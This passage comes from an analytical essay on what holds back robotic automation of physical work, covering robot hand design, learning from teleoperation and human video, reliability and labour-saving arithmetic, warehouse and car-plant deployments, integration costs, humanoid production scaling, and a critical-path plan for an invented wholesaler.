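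Most robots have much simpler hands. The dominant design since the 1960s has been two parallel fingers that open and close, and the German company Schunk sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use. Engineers can improve any one of these qualities, but doing so usually makes another worse.

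| Design choice | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More joints | The hand can turn an object between its fingers. | There are more small parts to control and more to break. |
| High gearing on small motors | The grip is stronger. | The fingers are slower and don't yield when something hits them, so they break more easily. |
| Very closely fitting gears | The fingers have less play and stop where they should. | The gears are expensive to make and can have more friction. |
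| Motors in the forearm that pull cables | The fingers are slim and strong. | The cables stretch and wear out. |
| Soft skin with touch sensors | The hand grips better and can detect slipping. | The skin wears out, and the sensors need wiring and processing. |

A prototype hand that Tianji Intelligence (2026) showed in November illustrates the current compromises. It has 21 independently driven joint movements, weighs 750 grams and can press with 10 newtons at each fingertip. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, two such fingertips could hold about 600 grams, which is enough for most fittings but not for a heavy valve. The company specifies a life of one million empty grasps, which the hand would reach in 116 days at one grasp every ten seconds, day and night.

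### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts more easily than a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. Jones and Tonetti rely on this observation, originally about robots, in their growth model.

The usual explanation is evolution. Animals that saw badly or moved clumsily have been dying young for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have reasoned abstractly for a tiny fraction of that time. Natural selection has therefore made seeing and grasping efficient and mostly unconscious, so they feel easy, while algebra feels hard because the brain has no specialized circuits for it. Because grasping is mostly unconscious, it is also an extreme case of tacit knowledge. Nobody can put into words how to pick up an elbow, whereas the sales director can at least state the discount.

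Robots may also struggle to handle objects because they have little data on touch to learn from. Language models learned from the enormous amount of reasoning people have written down, but people have recorded almost nothing of what their fingers felt. Even if evolution's head start can't be copied quickly, money and effort can fix the lack of recordings.

### How robots learn from data

The most common way to teach a robot is by remote control, or teleoperation. An operator moves a copy of the robot's arms, or a pair of handheld controllers, and the robot follows. A computer records the camera images and joint positions, and a neural network learns from them to predict the operator's next movement. The roboticist Benjie Holson, quoted by Brooks, says people typically record hundreds of repetitions of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. This method has enabled robots to handle soft objects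 such as towels. But the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches, and a network trained only on demonstrations without mistakes has no example of how to recover when the robot knocks a part over.

Developers make a vision-language-action model by further training a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet, this time on robots' movements. It may therefore recognise a brass pipe elbow, and understand a request to put the small one in the bag, before any robot has handled such a part.

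Simulation can produce training data much faster than real robots can, but it has difficulty with contact. With reinforcement learning, a real robot practises the task and learns from its successful attempts. This avoids simulator errors and can make the robot faster than its teachers. However, practice happens in real time, wears out the robot's hands, and often needs someone to put the fittings back in the bin. The company Physical Intelligence reported in March 2026 that a few hours of practice data could improve performance on precise tasks.

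### How π0.7 works

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, combines most of these methods. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about five billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Its inputs are:

- Pictures from up to four cameras, usually one at the front and one on each wrist, with up to six frames from the last few seconds.
- The positions of the robot's joints.
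- A text prompt with the task, the next step and the desired speed and quality.
- Sometimes, pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates.

The model outputs a sequence of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them and then switches to a newly predicted sequence, so it switches every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. This is fast enough to follow a towel as it unfolds, but usually too slow to catch a falling elbow.

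The model's inputs don't include touch, but the model can partly make up for this. If the command is to close the fingers completely and they stop 15 mm apart, something must be between them.

The training data include remote-controlled demonstrations on many kinds of robot, recordings of robots running earlier models, videos people filmed from their own point of view, and ordinary images and text. Some recordings show clumsy or failed attempts. Copying these would normally make a robot worse, so people rated the quality of each attempt from one to five and marked the mistakes. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality five and no mistakes.

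Ai and colleagues tested this idea on folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models on the best 30% of the demonstrations, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. Models trained with the ratings kept improving as lower-quality demonstrations were added, but without the ratings, more data could make the results worse. Companies can therefore use a lot of cheap, imperfect data that they would once have thrown away.

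π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar ones with a robot that has never done them. It also followed instructions much better than earlier models in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. Some new tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too long for it to do from a single request, but it could do them when someone talked it through each step. Ai and colleagues then used those spoken steps to train a model to give the instructions automatically. A packer might one day use the same method to teach a robot to keep chrome parts away from loose brass.

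The developers say they can't be sure which tasks are new to the model, because the training data are so large that they may contain something similar.

### The 100,000-year data gap

According to The Robot Report, technology leaders including Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect large amounts of data to make humanoid robots capable of factory work, or even surgery, within a few years. Goldberg agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots but expects this to take much longer.

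Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The text alone can take nearly that long. Reading 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without sleeping would take almost 90,000 years. The largest set of remote-control recordings that Goldberg knew of in 2025 contained about one year of data and had taken a little under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much data for robots as chatbots have would take about 100,000 years.

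More operators could speed up the recording. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which about 88,000 operators, each working 2,000 hours a year, could record in five years. At $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $17.5 billion. The largest technology companies could afford that and the robots. Getting varied data would be harder, and a robot wouldn't learn to bag an elbow from 100,000 years of towel folding.

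Goldberg doubts that existing videos can fill the gap. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional images. He recommends combining AI with traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough for paid work, which then produces more data. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, used this approach to sort packages and collected 22 years of data in four years. He therefore has both practical experience with the approach and a commercial interest in it.

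Since he wrote, companies have found a faster way to collect data, which is to have people wear recording devices while they do ordinary manual work. Generalist, a robotics company, had more than half a million hours (57 years) by April 2026. Nature Will (2026) announced a model in October that had trained on more than a million hours (114 years) of data from a human point of view. If these hours count in full, the gap has shrunk from 100,000-fold to about 900-fold in little more than a year. It would close in another ten years if the largest collection doubled each year, and in three if it grew tenfold each year.

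It is debatable whether these recordings count, because they are of people, while Goldberg's estimate concerns video combined with a robot's own motion commands. Generalist's results suggest that they are very valuable. The company first trained its models on human recordings, without robot data, and then trained GEN-1, its April model, on about one hour of robot data for each task.

| Task | No earlier training | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
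|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first two columns of results is good evidence that learning from people helps, because the untrained version was otherwise the same kind of model. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* also found that success rates rose with the amount of earlier training data. The step from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because the company improved the data, computing power and algorithms together.

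If a warehouse robot handles 1,000 fittings a day and a person needs two minutes to sort out each failure, a success rate of 80% creates almost seven hours of work for that person, while 99% creates 20 minutes. A success rate as high as 99% is also hard to confirm. Generalist showed GEN-1 packing 100 phones in a row without help, but a robot that failed 3% of the time would still manage this about once in 20 attempts. GEN-1's run of 1,800 packed blocks is much stronger evidence. Generalist says GEN-1 falls short of 99% on some of the tasks the company has tried.

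Later results suggest a robot may need very little data for each additional task. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests from August 2026 on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time. With five minutes of demonstrations and brief training, it succeeded 83% of the time. One robot that had learned to sweep a block into a bowl with a brush used a banana when it had no brush. The demonstration could also come from a simulator, although the model had never trained on simulated data. GEN-1.5 had been training for over eight months and was still improving.

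Google DeepMind reports similar results with new robots. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), one of its models can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The announcement gives no success rates. In all these cases the developers chose the tasks and tested their own models, so performance in someone else's warehouse may well be lower.

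These results suggest that 100,000 years is a poor forecast. Robots can learn from internet images and human recordings, so they don't have to match a chatbot's hours of training. Goldberg's more general warning is better supported. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth, so a company that records more of the same kind of data will gain little.

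### Whether dexterity requires touch

Brooks has a different objection to training humanoid robots on videos of people at work, as companies such as Figure and Tesla were planning to do. He thinks such videos leave out the most important information, which is touch, so more hours of video wouldn't solve the problem. He argues that AI learned to handle speech, images and text so well because engineers had already found ways to record them that kept what people need. A telephone line, for example, preserves the parts of a voice that make it intelligible. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. In September 2025 he expected the first profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

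He too has an interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why the robots aren't humanoid. But he is right that a video of someone tightening a fitting looks almost the same whether or not the thread is engaging properly.

To show how far robots had to go, Brooks pointed to fifteen everyday tasks that Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. Three months later, Physical Intelligence reported that its latest model had solved several of these tasks after extra training on them. By April, π0.7 could make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out about as well as models trained specially for those tasks. It could also peel vegetables and make espresso. The robots did all this with two-fingered grippers and no touch sensors, so robots need touch for fewer tasks than Brooks's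 argument implies. Holson has since proposed a harder set of tasks.

Other researchers are now recording touch. NVIDIA built a wearable frame for the hand that measures fingertip force as well as movement, and used the recordings to train a model called GR00T 2. ROBOTERA (2026), which makes the five-fingered hands used in a demonstration of the model, reports that the robot struck a match, lit a lamp and put the match in water in 75% of attempts. It made banana yogurt in 60% and scooped granola in 80%. Lighting a match is close to Brooks's example, and robots learned to do it much sooner than one might expect from his timetable, but they can't yet do it reliably enough for paid work.

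This result fits his view that force matters but doesn't prove it, because the announcement includes no comparison with a model trained on movement alone. Google DeepMind's model can tie knots and seal a zip-top bag with a five-fingered hand. Parada says the company is still working on the precision and speed needed to reach human dexterity.

Touch is probably least important when the robot can see what it is doing and a small error does no damage, as when it drops a pipe elbow into a bag. Touch matters more when the fingers hide the object, or when the force needed depends on something the robot can't see, such as whether a thread has engaged. The wholesaler sells far more fittings than it assembles, so much of its work is the easier kind.

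### Whether hands or control are the tighter limit

Letting a person operate the robot is a good way to tell weak hardware from weak control. If the person succeeds at a task where the AI fails, the hardware is good enough and the AI needs to improve. If the person fails too, the robot's hand may be inadequate, but the operator may also lack practice or be unable to feel what the robot is touching.

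Ai and colleagues made this comparison on folding a T-shirt, using a robot with two large industrial arms. The training data had no examples of this robot folding laundry. Ten expert operators, with an average of 375 hours' experience on various robots, tried the task on this robot for the first time. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts and π0.7 in 80%. The operators completed slightly more of the task on average, at 90.9% compared with 85.6%.

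All ten people could presumably fold a T-shirt with their own hands, but they failed about one time in five when using this robot. Better intelligence alone would therefore not have helped much on a first attempt. However, the arms were awkward to operate and poorly suited to precise grasps, and both the people and the model would probably improve with practice. The 80% success rate is a limit for beginners, and the robot may be capable of much better.

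Other evidence suggests that control is holding robots back more than hardware. The robots that ran π0.7 all had simple two-fingered grippers, which were good enough for success rates above 90% on many familiar tasks. On a new task, the rate can fall to 60–80% even though the robot and its gripper are the same. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. It could also work faster than the people who demonstrated its tasks, so the demonstrations hadn't used the hardware's full speed.

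Some people with artificial limbs farm, weld and work in construction using a split hook, which is little more than two rigid fingers on a cable. They can feel some of the force through the cable but have no sensation in the hook itself. This suggests that an intelligent controller can do a great deal with a crude hand, though these workers usually have years of practice and some also have a natural hand.

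Hardware is more likely to be the limit when a job needs great force in a small space, such as loosening a seized nut behind a boiler, or when the hand must turn an object without putting it down. Firms can avoid some of these jobs by changing the work. They can attach a screwdriver to a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to hold one. The wholesaler could keep each size of elbow in its own bin, which would prevent the most expensive mistake without better AI.

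The wholesaler could also have an experienced operator run a robot by remote control in its warehouse for a week. If the operator can bag pipe elbows and wrap chrome taps without scratching them, better AI should eventually be able to do the same with that robot. If the operator is still dropping taps at the end of the week, the wholesaler probably needs a better robot hand or a different way to pack taps.

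## What it takes to put robots to work in large numbers

If a robot passes the remote-control test in the wholesaler's warehouse, the firm will know that the machine can bag elbow joints and wrap taps, but most of the project will still lie ahead. The robot has to work all day with little help, keep up with orders, pass a safety assessment, fit into an old building and stay in working order. Manufacturers will also have to build robots for the other firms that want them.

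### How reliability limits the labour saved

A robot that makes 600 picks an hour and succeeds 99% of the time fails six times an hour. At 99.99%, it fails about once every 17 hours. Suppose each failure takes a person two minutes to fix, including the walk, and each robot does the work of one picker.

| Success rate | Failures per robot | Attendant's time per robot | Robots per attendant | Labour saved |
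|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 an hour | 60 minutes an hour | 1 | None |
| 99% | 6 an hour | 12 minutes an hour | 5 | 80% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 minutes | 72 seconds an hour | 50 | 98% |
| 99.99% | 1 in 17 hours | 7 seconds an hour | 500 | 99.8% |

The real savings would be a little smaller, because two robots sometimes fail at once and one of them has to wait. Still, a company with hundreds of robots gets most of the benefit at 99%, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% hardly changes its wage bill.

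A small firm such as the wholesaler, by contrast, would need an attendant for less than four minutes an hour with three robots at 99.9%, but somebody would still have to be in the building. To leave even one robot alone for an eight-hour night, the firm would want it to make 4,800 picks without a failure, and at 99.99% the chance of that is 62%. It would help more if the robot could put a difficult item aside and carry on, so that a person could deal with the night's failures in the morning.

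Such high success rates take a long time to confirm. *Habilis-β* (2026) proposes running a robot continuously, typically for an hour, and counting every time it exceeds a time limit or an operator has to stop it. This is much more informative than a video of one success. But at 600 picks an hour, a one-hour test can't distinguish a 99.9% success rate from 99.99%. To be 95% confident that a robot fails at most once in 10,000 picks on average, a tester would need about 30,000 picks in a row without a failure, which takes 50 hours.

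Remote operators can make an unreliable robot more useful. If someone at a screen can fix a failure in 20 seconds, one operator can look after 30 robots at 99% reliability instead of five. This works only when the robot's arms can fix the problem, so a part that has rolled under a shelf still needs someone on site. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures, a person takes control, and the developers retrain the robots on the corrections. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for an older method.

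Remotely assisted work is easy to mistake for autonomous work. *CostNav* (2025) reproduces a delivery-robot company's description of its operations around the start of 2024. The company estimated that its robots could navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously. Remote staff supervised them by video and helped at some road crossings and blocked paths, so a pedestrian could not tell whether anyone was steering a passing robot. Other staff cleaned and tested the robots every morning.

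### Amazon's stowing robot

The most detailed public record of a robot doing warehouse work comes from Amazon. Its warehouses keep goods in fabric bookcases, with elastic bands across the front of each compartment to hold items in. Putting a new item into a crowded compartment is called stowing, and people at Amazon do it more than 14 billion times a year. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that does it with specialised hardware. One machine pulls the bands aside. An arm then uses a thin metal plank to push the items in the compartment together, and small conveyor belts inside its gripper feed the new item into the gap.

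Amazon's staff checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

- 85.9% succeeded.
- 9.3% were unproductive. The robot kept hold of the item and sent it back for another attempt, which cost only time.
- 4.8% caused a defect that someone should put right. Usually an item fell on the floor, and 0.24% of attempts damaged something.

In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, while people on the same floor averaged 243. In a separate randomised test, software trained to predict which attempts would succeed raised the robots' rate by about 7%, which would nearly close the gap.

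The robots are therefore fast enough, but at these rates each one causes about 13 defects an hour. Every three robots also need one person to inspect the incoming goods and place them on a conveyor. If each defect takes a minute to fix, three robots need about 1.6 people and do the work of 2.8, which saves roughly 40% of the labour. Cutting the defects by nine-tenths would raise the saving to about 62%. Further improvements to the stowing robot would then save almost no more labour, because nearly all the remaining work would be in feeding it. This estimate leaves out maintenance staff, and the robot has probably improved since early 2025.

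Hudson and colleagues write that Amazon must focus on reducing defects before expanding further. Amazon wants the robot to handle 80% of the items in a warehouse. If robots stowed 80% of the 14 billion items at the measured defect rate, they would create about 630 million defects a year.

### A million robots and one withdrawal

Amazon has more than a million robots and over 1.5 million employees, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026). BTW Media points out that the robot total combines very different machines, so it is less impressive than it sounds. Some carry shelves to workers at many sites, while others have operated in only one building. Amazon's picking robot with a sense of touch passes items it can't handle to people, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey of robots in use.

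Even Amazon introduces new robot arms slowly. Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch, has worked in Spokane and Hamburg since 2025, but Infobae reports that Amazon does not plan to use it more widely until 2027. STARK, which lifts full containers from conveyors onto carts, began in Barcelona and should reach 15 European sites by 2027, according to FreightWaves' *Robots drive $10B Amazon investment for European fulfillment centers*. But Amazon expects its total number of robot arms to more than double this year.

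In January 2026, Amazon shelved Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted robotic system it had introduced only months earlier as a way to speed up same-day delivery. TechRepublic's *Amazon Shelves Blue Jay Warehouse Robot Months After Its Debut* (2026) attributes the decision to high costs, complicated manufacturing and trouble putting the system into use, none of which would have shown up in a demonstration of the arm picking up a parcel. Amazon moved on to a modular design called Orbital.

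Robots also create work. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, combines eight robotic systems and needs 30% more staff in maintenance, reliability and engineering, according to Automated Warehouse's *Amazon deploys 1 millionth robot, launches new AI foundation model*. Amazon's Tye Brady told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with 1,000 employees could still have that many or more as robots took on more work, because it would process more orders and more unusual cases would need a person. Amazon has an interest in saying so. And if each employee handles more orders, Amazon needs fewer people for the same quantity of goods, even if no warehouse cuts staff.

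### Humanoids in car plants

Car makers already use robots to weld, but people often load the parts. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, two humanoid robots from the company Figure loaded parts in an 11-month trial that ended in 2025. They took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed three at a time on a fixture, within 5 millimetres of the right position. Conventional robots then welded them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and 90,000 parts loaded.

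That is about 72 parts an hour. BMW allowed 84 seconds for each set of three, so a robot that never paused could have loaded 129 an hour. Stoppages on the line may explain the difference. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* notes that car makers publish almost no figures for people doing the same work.

Figure aimed for more than 99% of sets placed correctly and no human interventions in a shift, but has not published results for either goal. Meeting both is hard because a ten-hour shift has room for 428 sets, so a robot that placed 99% correctly would get about four wrong and have to correct them all itself. The forearm, which packs several joints and their electronics into a small space, broke down more than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist for its next model. The trial's 1,250 hours were too short to establish how long such a robot lasts, because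 a machine that runs 20 hours a day reaches that total in about two months.

BMW considers the trial a success and is continuing. Figure's newer robot will put parts in order for the Spartanburg assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. In Leipzig, BMW chose a different humanoid, AEON, which rolls on wheels because factory floors are flat. According to BMWBLOG's *Inside BMW's Humanoid Robot Reveal* (2026), the project began in December 2025, with a wider test planned for April, a full pilot for the summer, and two robots in production by the end of 2026. AEON's maker says the robot can learn a task from 20 demonstrations. If so, teaching it takes much less time than the year BMW set aside for testing it.

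Other car makers are at a similar stage. Hyundai tested a humanoid in October 2025 and plans to use it in production from 2028. Renault wants ten humanoids by the end of 2026 and 350 by the end of 2027, although it says human dexterity and quick decisions remain irreplaceable. Centrum.cz found no company that had published evidence of a humanoid paying for itself on an assembly line.

### Safety approval

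A conventional industrial robot usually works behind a fence and stops when someone opens the gate. A two-legged robot can't safely stop by cutting power to its motors, because it would fall over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) expects humanoids to meet international safety standards and to match existing machines on speed, energy use and maintenance.

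Safety experts have to assess the whole installation, since an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous when it holds a knife. Robots that learn are harder to assess, because each software update can change how they move. AI could prepare the documents and simulate thousands of accidents overnight, but someone would still have to test the real machine and accept responsibility for it. The wholesaler could avoid much of this by keeping its robots in a fenced area, but it would then have to move every box in and out.

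### Why the robot is a small part of the bill

In January 2026, the federation valued the world market for new industrial robots at a record $16.7 billion. Factories install a little over half a million a year, so the average robot costs about $30,000. For that price, a firm gets an arm that can repeat any movement, but nothing yet supplies it with objects to pick up or signals when to move. Turning the arm into a working installation is called integration. The following invented figures show why the price of the arm may matter little to the wholesaler's budget.

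| Part of the project | Cost |
|---|---|
| Robot arm | £25,000 |
| Gripper, cameras and computer | £20,000 |
| Conveyors, bins and fence | £35,000 |
| Connection to the order system | £20,000 |
| Design, programming and testing | £70,000 |
| Safety assessment and training | £10,000 |
| **Total** | **£180,000** |

If the robot saves £30,000 a year, the project takes six years to pay for itself. Getting the robot arm for free would shorten this by ten months. If AI did four-fifths of the design, programming, testing and connection work, the total cost would fall to £108,000 and the project would pay for itself in 3.6 years.

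In The Robot Report, Eric Johnson of the automation company Bright Machines says the key measure is the cost of configuring a robot. Arms have become much cheaper over 50 years and last for tens of millions of cycles, but a typical factory still needs control, systems, process and mechanical engineers present at the same time to get much done. Each kind of software works only with its own hardware, and a small change means recompiling the programs. Johnson's company sells a remedy for these problems, and the article doesn't give figures for how much of the cost comes from integration. His description fits a one-off installation better than Amazon's, where one design can serve many sites.

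Humanoids appeal to car makers mainly because they might avoid some of the cost of converting an old factory for conventional robots, which is often more than the cost of the machines. A humanoid could, in principle, use the space as it is. According to a study that Centrum.cz cites, a humanoid system costs 2.2 to 4.9 million Czech crowns (very roughly $100,000 to $230,000), and the price should fall to about $60,000 by the end of the decade. The study also estimates that a humanoid at that price should pay for itself within a year in labour-intensive work. But this assumes that components become cheaper and that the robot works reliably.

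### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed over 600,000 that year. China accounted for 59% of installations. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At the forecast growth rate, annual installations would double in about ten years.

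The federation also counted almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, of which 117,000 were for transport and logistics. South Korea has the most industrial robots relative to its manufacturing workforce, with 1,066 for every 10,000 employees, according to the federation's *Press Releases* (2026). That is still more than nine employees per robot, though many of those employees do office work. The world average is about 66 employees per robot.

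Humanoids are far less common, and nobody knows exactly how many there are. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 shipped worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026).

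Counterpoint Research, which produced the figure of 22,000, has since counted another 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000. Counterpoint's estimate for 2025 is less clear. The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports a forecast of more than 50,000 for 2026, "up 2.1 times". This implies about 24,000 in 2025 if the phrase means 2.1 times as many, or about 16,000 if it means an increase of 210%.

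Few humanoid robots do factory work. Ведомости's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that shops, amusement parks and public transport are driving the growth in shipments, while use in factories and warehouses is mostly experimental. One project in Chinese pharmacies has moved from a trial to daily operation. Counterpoint expects more growth in industrial use in the first half of 2027.

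### From 54,000 a year to 100 million

Going from 20,000 robots a year to 100 million takes about 12 doublings, or 12 years at one doubling a year and six years at two. Starting from 54,000 a year takes about 11 doublings, so production would reach 100 million a year in 2037 at one doubling a year and in 2032 at two. Counterpoint's figures imply between 1.1 and 1.6 doublings from 2025 to 2026.

Estimates of the number of humanoids in early 2026 differ by less than one doubling, so the disagreement hardly matters here. The growth rate matters much more. If humanoid production grew as slowly as the forecast for industrial robots, the same 11 doublings would take more than a century.

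A few years of doubling from a low base is fairly easy, because robot makers can buy motors, bearings and batteries that other industries already use. Later, suppliers will have to expand specifically to meet demand from robot makers. If a humanoid has 30 actuators, the motors and gears that move its joints, this year's production requires 1.6 million actuators, and making 100 million robots a year would require three billion. If each robot contains 2 kg of rare-earth magnets, demand would rise from about 100 tonnes a year to 200,000. A robot maker can add a shift at an assembly plant within months, but new mines, refineries and precision gear factories usually take years to build, and their builders must be confident that the orders will come.

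Reliability therefore limits production as well as the use of each robot. The Standard notes that entertainment, research and collecting training data have been important markets so far. These customers don't need a robot that works unattended for 17 hours, but they won't buy 100 million a year. At $60,000 each, that many robots would cost $6 trillion a year, and employers would pay that only if the machines did a great deal of useful work.

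If they did, the money to expand would be easy to find. Investors valued Figure at $39 billion in September 2025, long before it had any such sales. Car factories could switch to making robots because they already have assembly lines and suppliers of motors. AI could design actuators that use fewer magnets, and robots could do much of the robot building. Simpler designs would also help. AEON needs no legs, and a two-fingered gripper has far fewer joints than a hand.

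The target may also be too high. Amazon requires its stowing robot to be able to run more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week, about 3.5 times a full-time employee's hours. Working at human speed, 30 million such robots could do the work of about 100 million people. Reaching 30 million a year takes nearly two fewer doublings than reaching 100 million.

### Simpler machines in redesigned buildings

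Amazon's oldest warehouse robots came from Kiva Systems, which it bought in 2012. These wheeled machines have no hands. They slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker, which removed most of the walking but did not solve the problem of grasping a million different products. Laboratories have automated more of their work, but in a narrower field. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites automated laboratories that have run for 8 to 17 days, using standard equipment and a restricted set of experiments.

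The wholesaler could ask manufacturers to deliver elbow joints in sealed bags of ten, packed in trays of one standard size. A simple machine could push a tray off a shelf and keep an accurate count of the bags left, so the stock record would no longer show 46 valves when there are 34. Perhaps 3,000 of the firm's 30,000 items account for most of its orders, and it could start with those. But the manufacturers would have to agree on the tray, and a contractor who wants seven elbows would have to buy ten.

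Redesigning a warehouse for simple machines lets a firm use equipment that already exists and seldom fails. But buildings last for decades, and a firm can't easily close its only warehouse for a year to rebuild it. Redesign also doesn't help drivers unload at building sites, because the wholesaler can't redesign every site. And a capable humanoid robot might arrive five years after the firm has paid for new racks. The simple machines are probably still the safer choice for a new warehouse with steady orders, but waiting may be reasonable for an old one with many odd items.

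### People directed by AI

An organisation can employ people for physical work and let AI run everything else instead of waiting for robots, as with Luna at the shop in San Francisco. At the wholesaler, an agent could tell a new picker through an earpiece which bin holds the contractor's usual elbows, then use a small camera to check that the size is right. The picker would need hardly any training. If 80 of the firm's 200 employees do physical work and agents replace the rest, the firm maintains its output with 60% fewer people.

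This needs no new factories or magnets, so it could spread as fast as the software does. It wouldn't be full automation, but a shortage of robots would limit how many workers the firm could replace without limiting its sales. The work may be less pleasant than the job it replaces. Infobae quotes a business professor at George Mason University who warns that a machine working beside people can impose its pace on them. A coalition of unions reported in 2021 and 2022 that injury rates were higher in Amazon's warehouses with robots than in those without, though the unions were campaigning against Amazon's working conditions and the warehouses may differ in other ways. The concern about pace applies equally to an AI supervisor that sends the next instruction as soon as a box is full.

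Pickers with cameras would also record the kind of data that robots now learn from. If the pickers agreed to help train robots to replace them, after a year the wholesaler would have many thousands of hours of video of people handling its own fittings in its warehouse.

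## How the three delays combine, and how long they may last

A year of video from the wholesaler's pickers would help to train a robot. But the robot would still have to look up the pipe elbows the contractor ordered in the order system, and the elbows would have to be where the system lists them. So the robot depends on both the software and a standard way of storing goods. The software in turn depends on someone finding out how the firm works, for instance whether the clerks quietly hold back valves for favoured customers.

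New software then changes the work it was designed for, as Lehman observed. Once robots keep the stock figures accurate, the sales staff may start promising same-day delivery, and the firm must map this new practice and write software for it. If each round of changes creates a fraction r of the previous round's work, the total work is 1/(1 − r) times that of the first round. The total is a third more than the first round if r is a quarter, and double the first round if r is a half.

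Progress on one bottleneck can also make up for a lack of progress on another. A firm that puts its parts in standard trays can use a machine with no dexterity, and it doesn't need the trays if its robot can pick a part out of a mixed bin. An agent that can use the clerk's screen doesn't need a new interface. A firm will choose whichever route is cheapest, so adding up separate estimates for software, practices and robots would overstate the delay.

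### A critical path for the wholesaler

A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent steps, which sets the earliest finishing date. The durations below are illustrative guesses for the invented wholesaler, first with ordinary tools and then with AI that can do most individual tasks as well as a competent employee.

| Stage | What must come first | Ordinary tools | Capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
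| Mapping how the firm works | Nothing | 6 months | 2 months |
| Redesigning and building the software | Mapping | 12 months | 2 months |
| Running the old and new systems in parallel | New software | 6 months | 6 months |
| Ordering, installing and testing robots | Mapping | 15 months | 12 months |

Software and robots can go ahead at the same time once the mapping is done, so the total is

mapping + the longer of (building + parallel running) and (robots)

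With ordinary tools, the project takes 6 + 18 = 24 months. The robots are ready after 21 months, three months before the software. With capable AI, the project takes 2 + 12 = 14 months. The software is ready after ten months, four months before the robots. AI makes mapping and building 4.5 times as fast, but the whole project only 1.7 times as fast.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the plan with capable AI.

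| Change | Software ready | Robots ready | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 10 | Month 14 | 14 months |
| AI builds the software instantly | Month 8 | Month 14 | 14 months |
| Staff are slow to explain their work, so mapping takes 6 months | Month 14 | Month 18 | 18 months |
| Parallel running takes 12 months, to include the year-end accounts | Month 16 | Month 14 | 16 months |
| Robots take 6 months | Month 10 | Month 8 | 10 months |
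| Robots take 24 months | Month 10 | Month 26 | 26 months |

Making programming instant would not shorten the project, because the software is already finished before the robots are ready. Each extra month of mapping delays completion by a month. Halving the time needed for the robots saves four months rather than six, because parallel running then becomes the limit. Replaying old orders instead of waiting for new ones helps only after that change.

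Fast software work saves more time when plans keep changing. If each round of changes creates half as much mapping and building as the one before, those two stages take twice as long in total. With ordinary tools, the project then takes 42 months instead of 24. With capable AI, the software is ready in month 14 instead of month 10, still no later than the robots.

Plans like this tend to be too optimistic, because the firm needs both the software and the robots. If each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that both are on time is only 64%.

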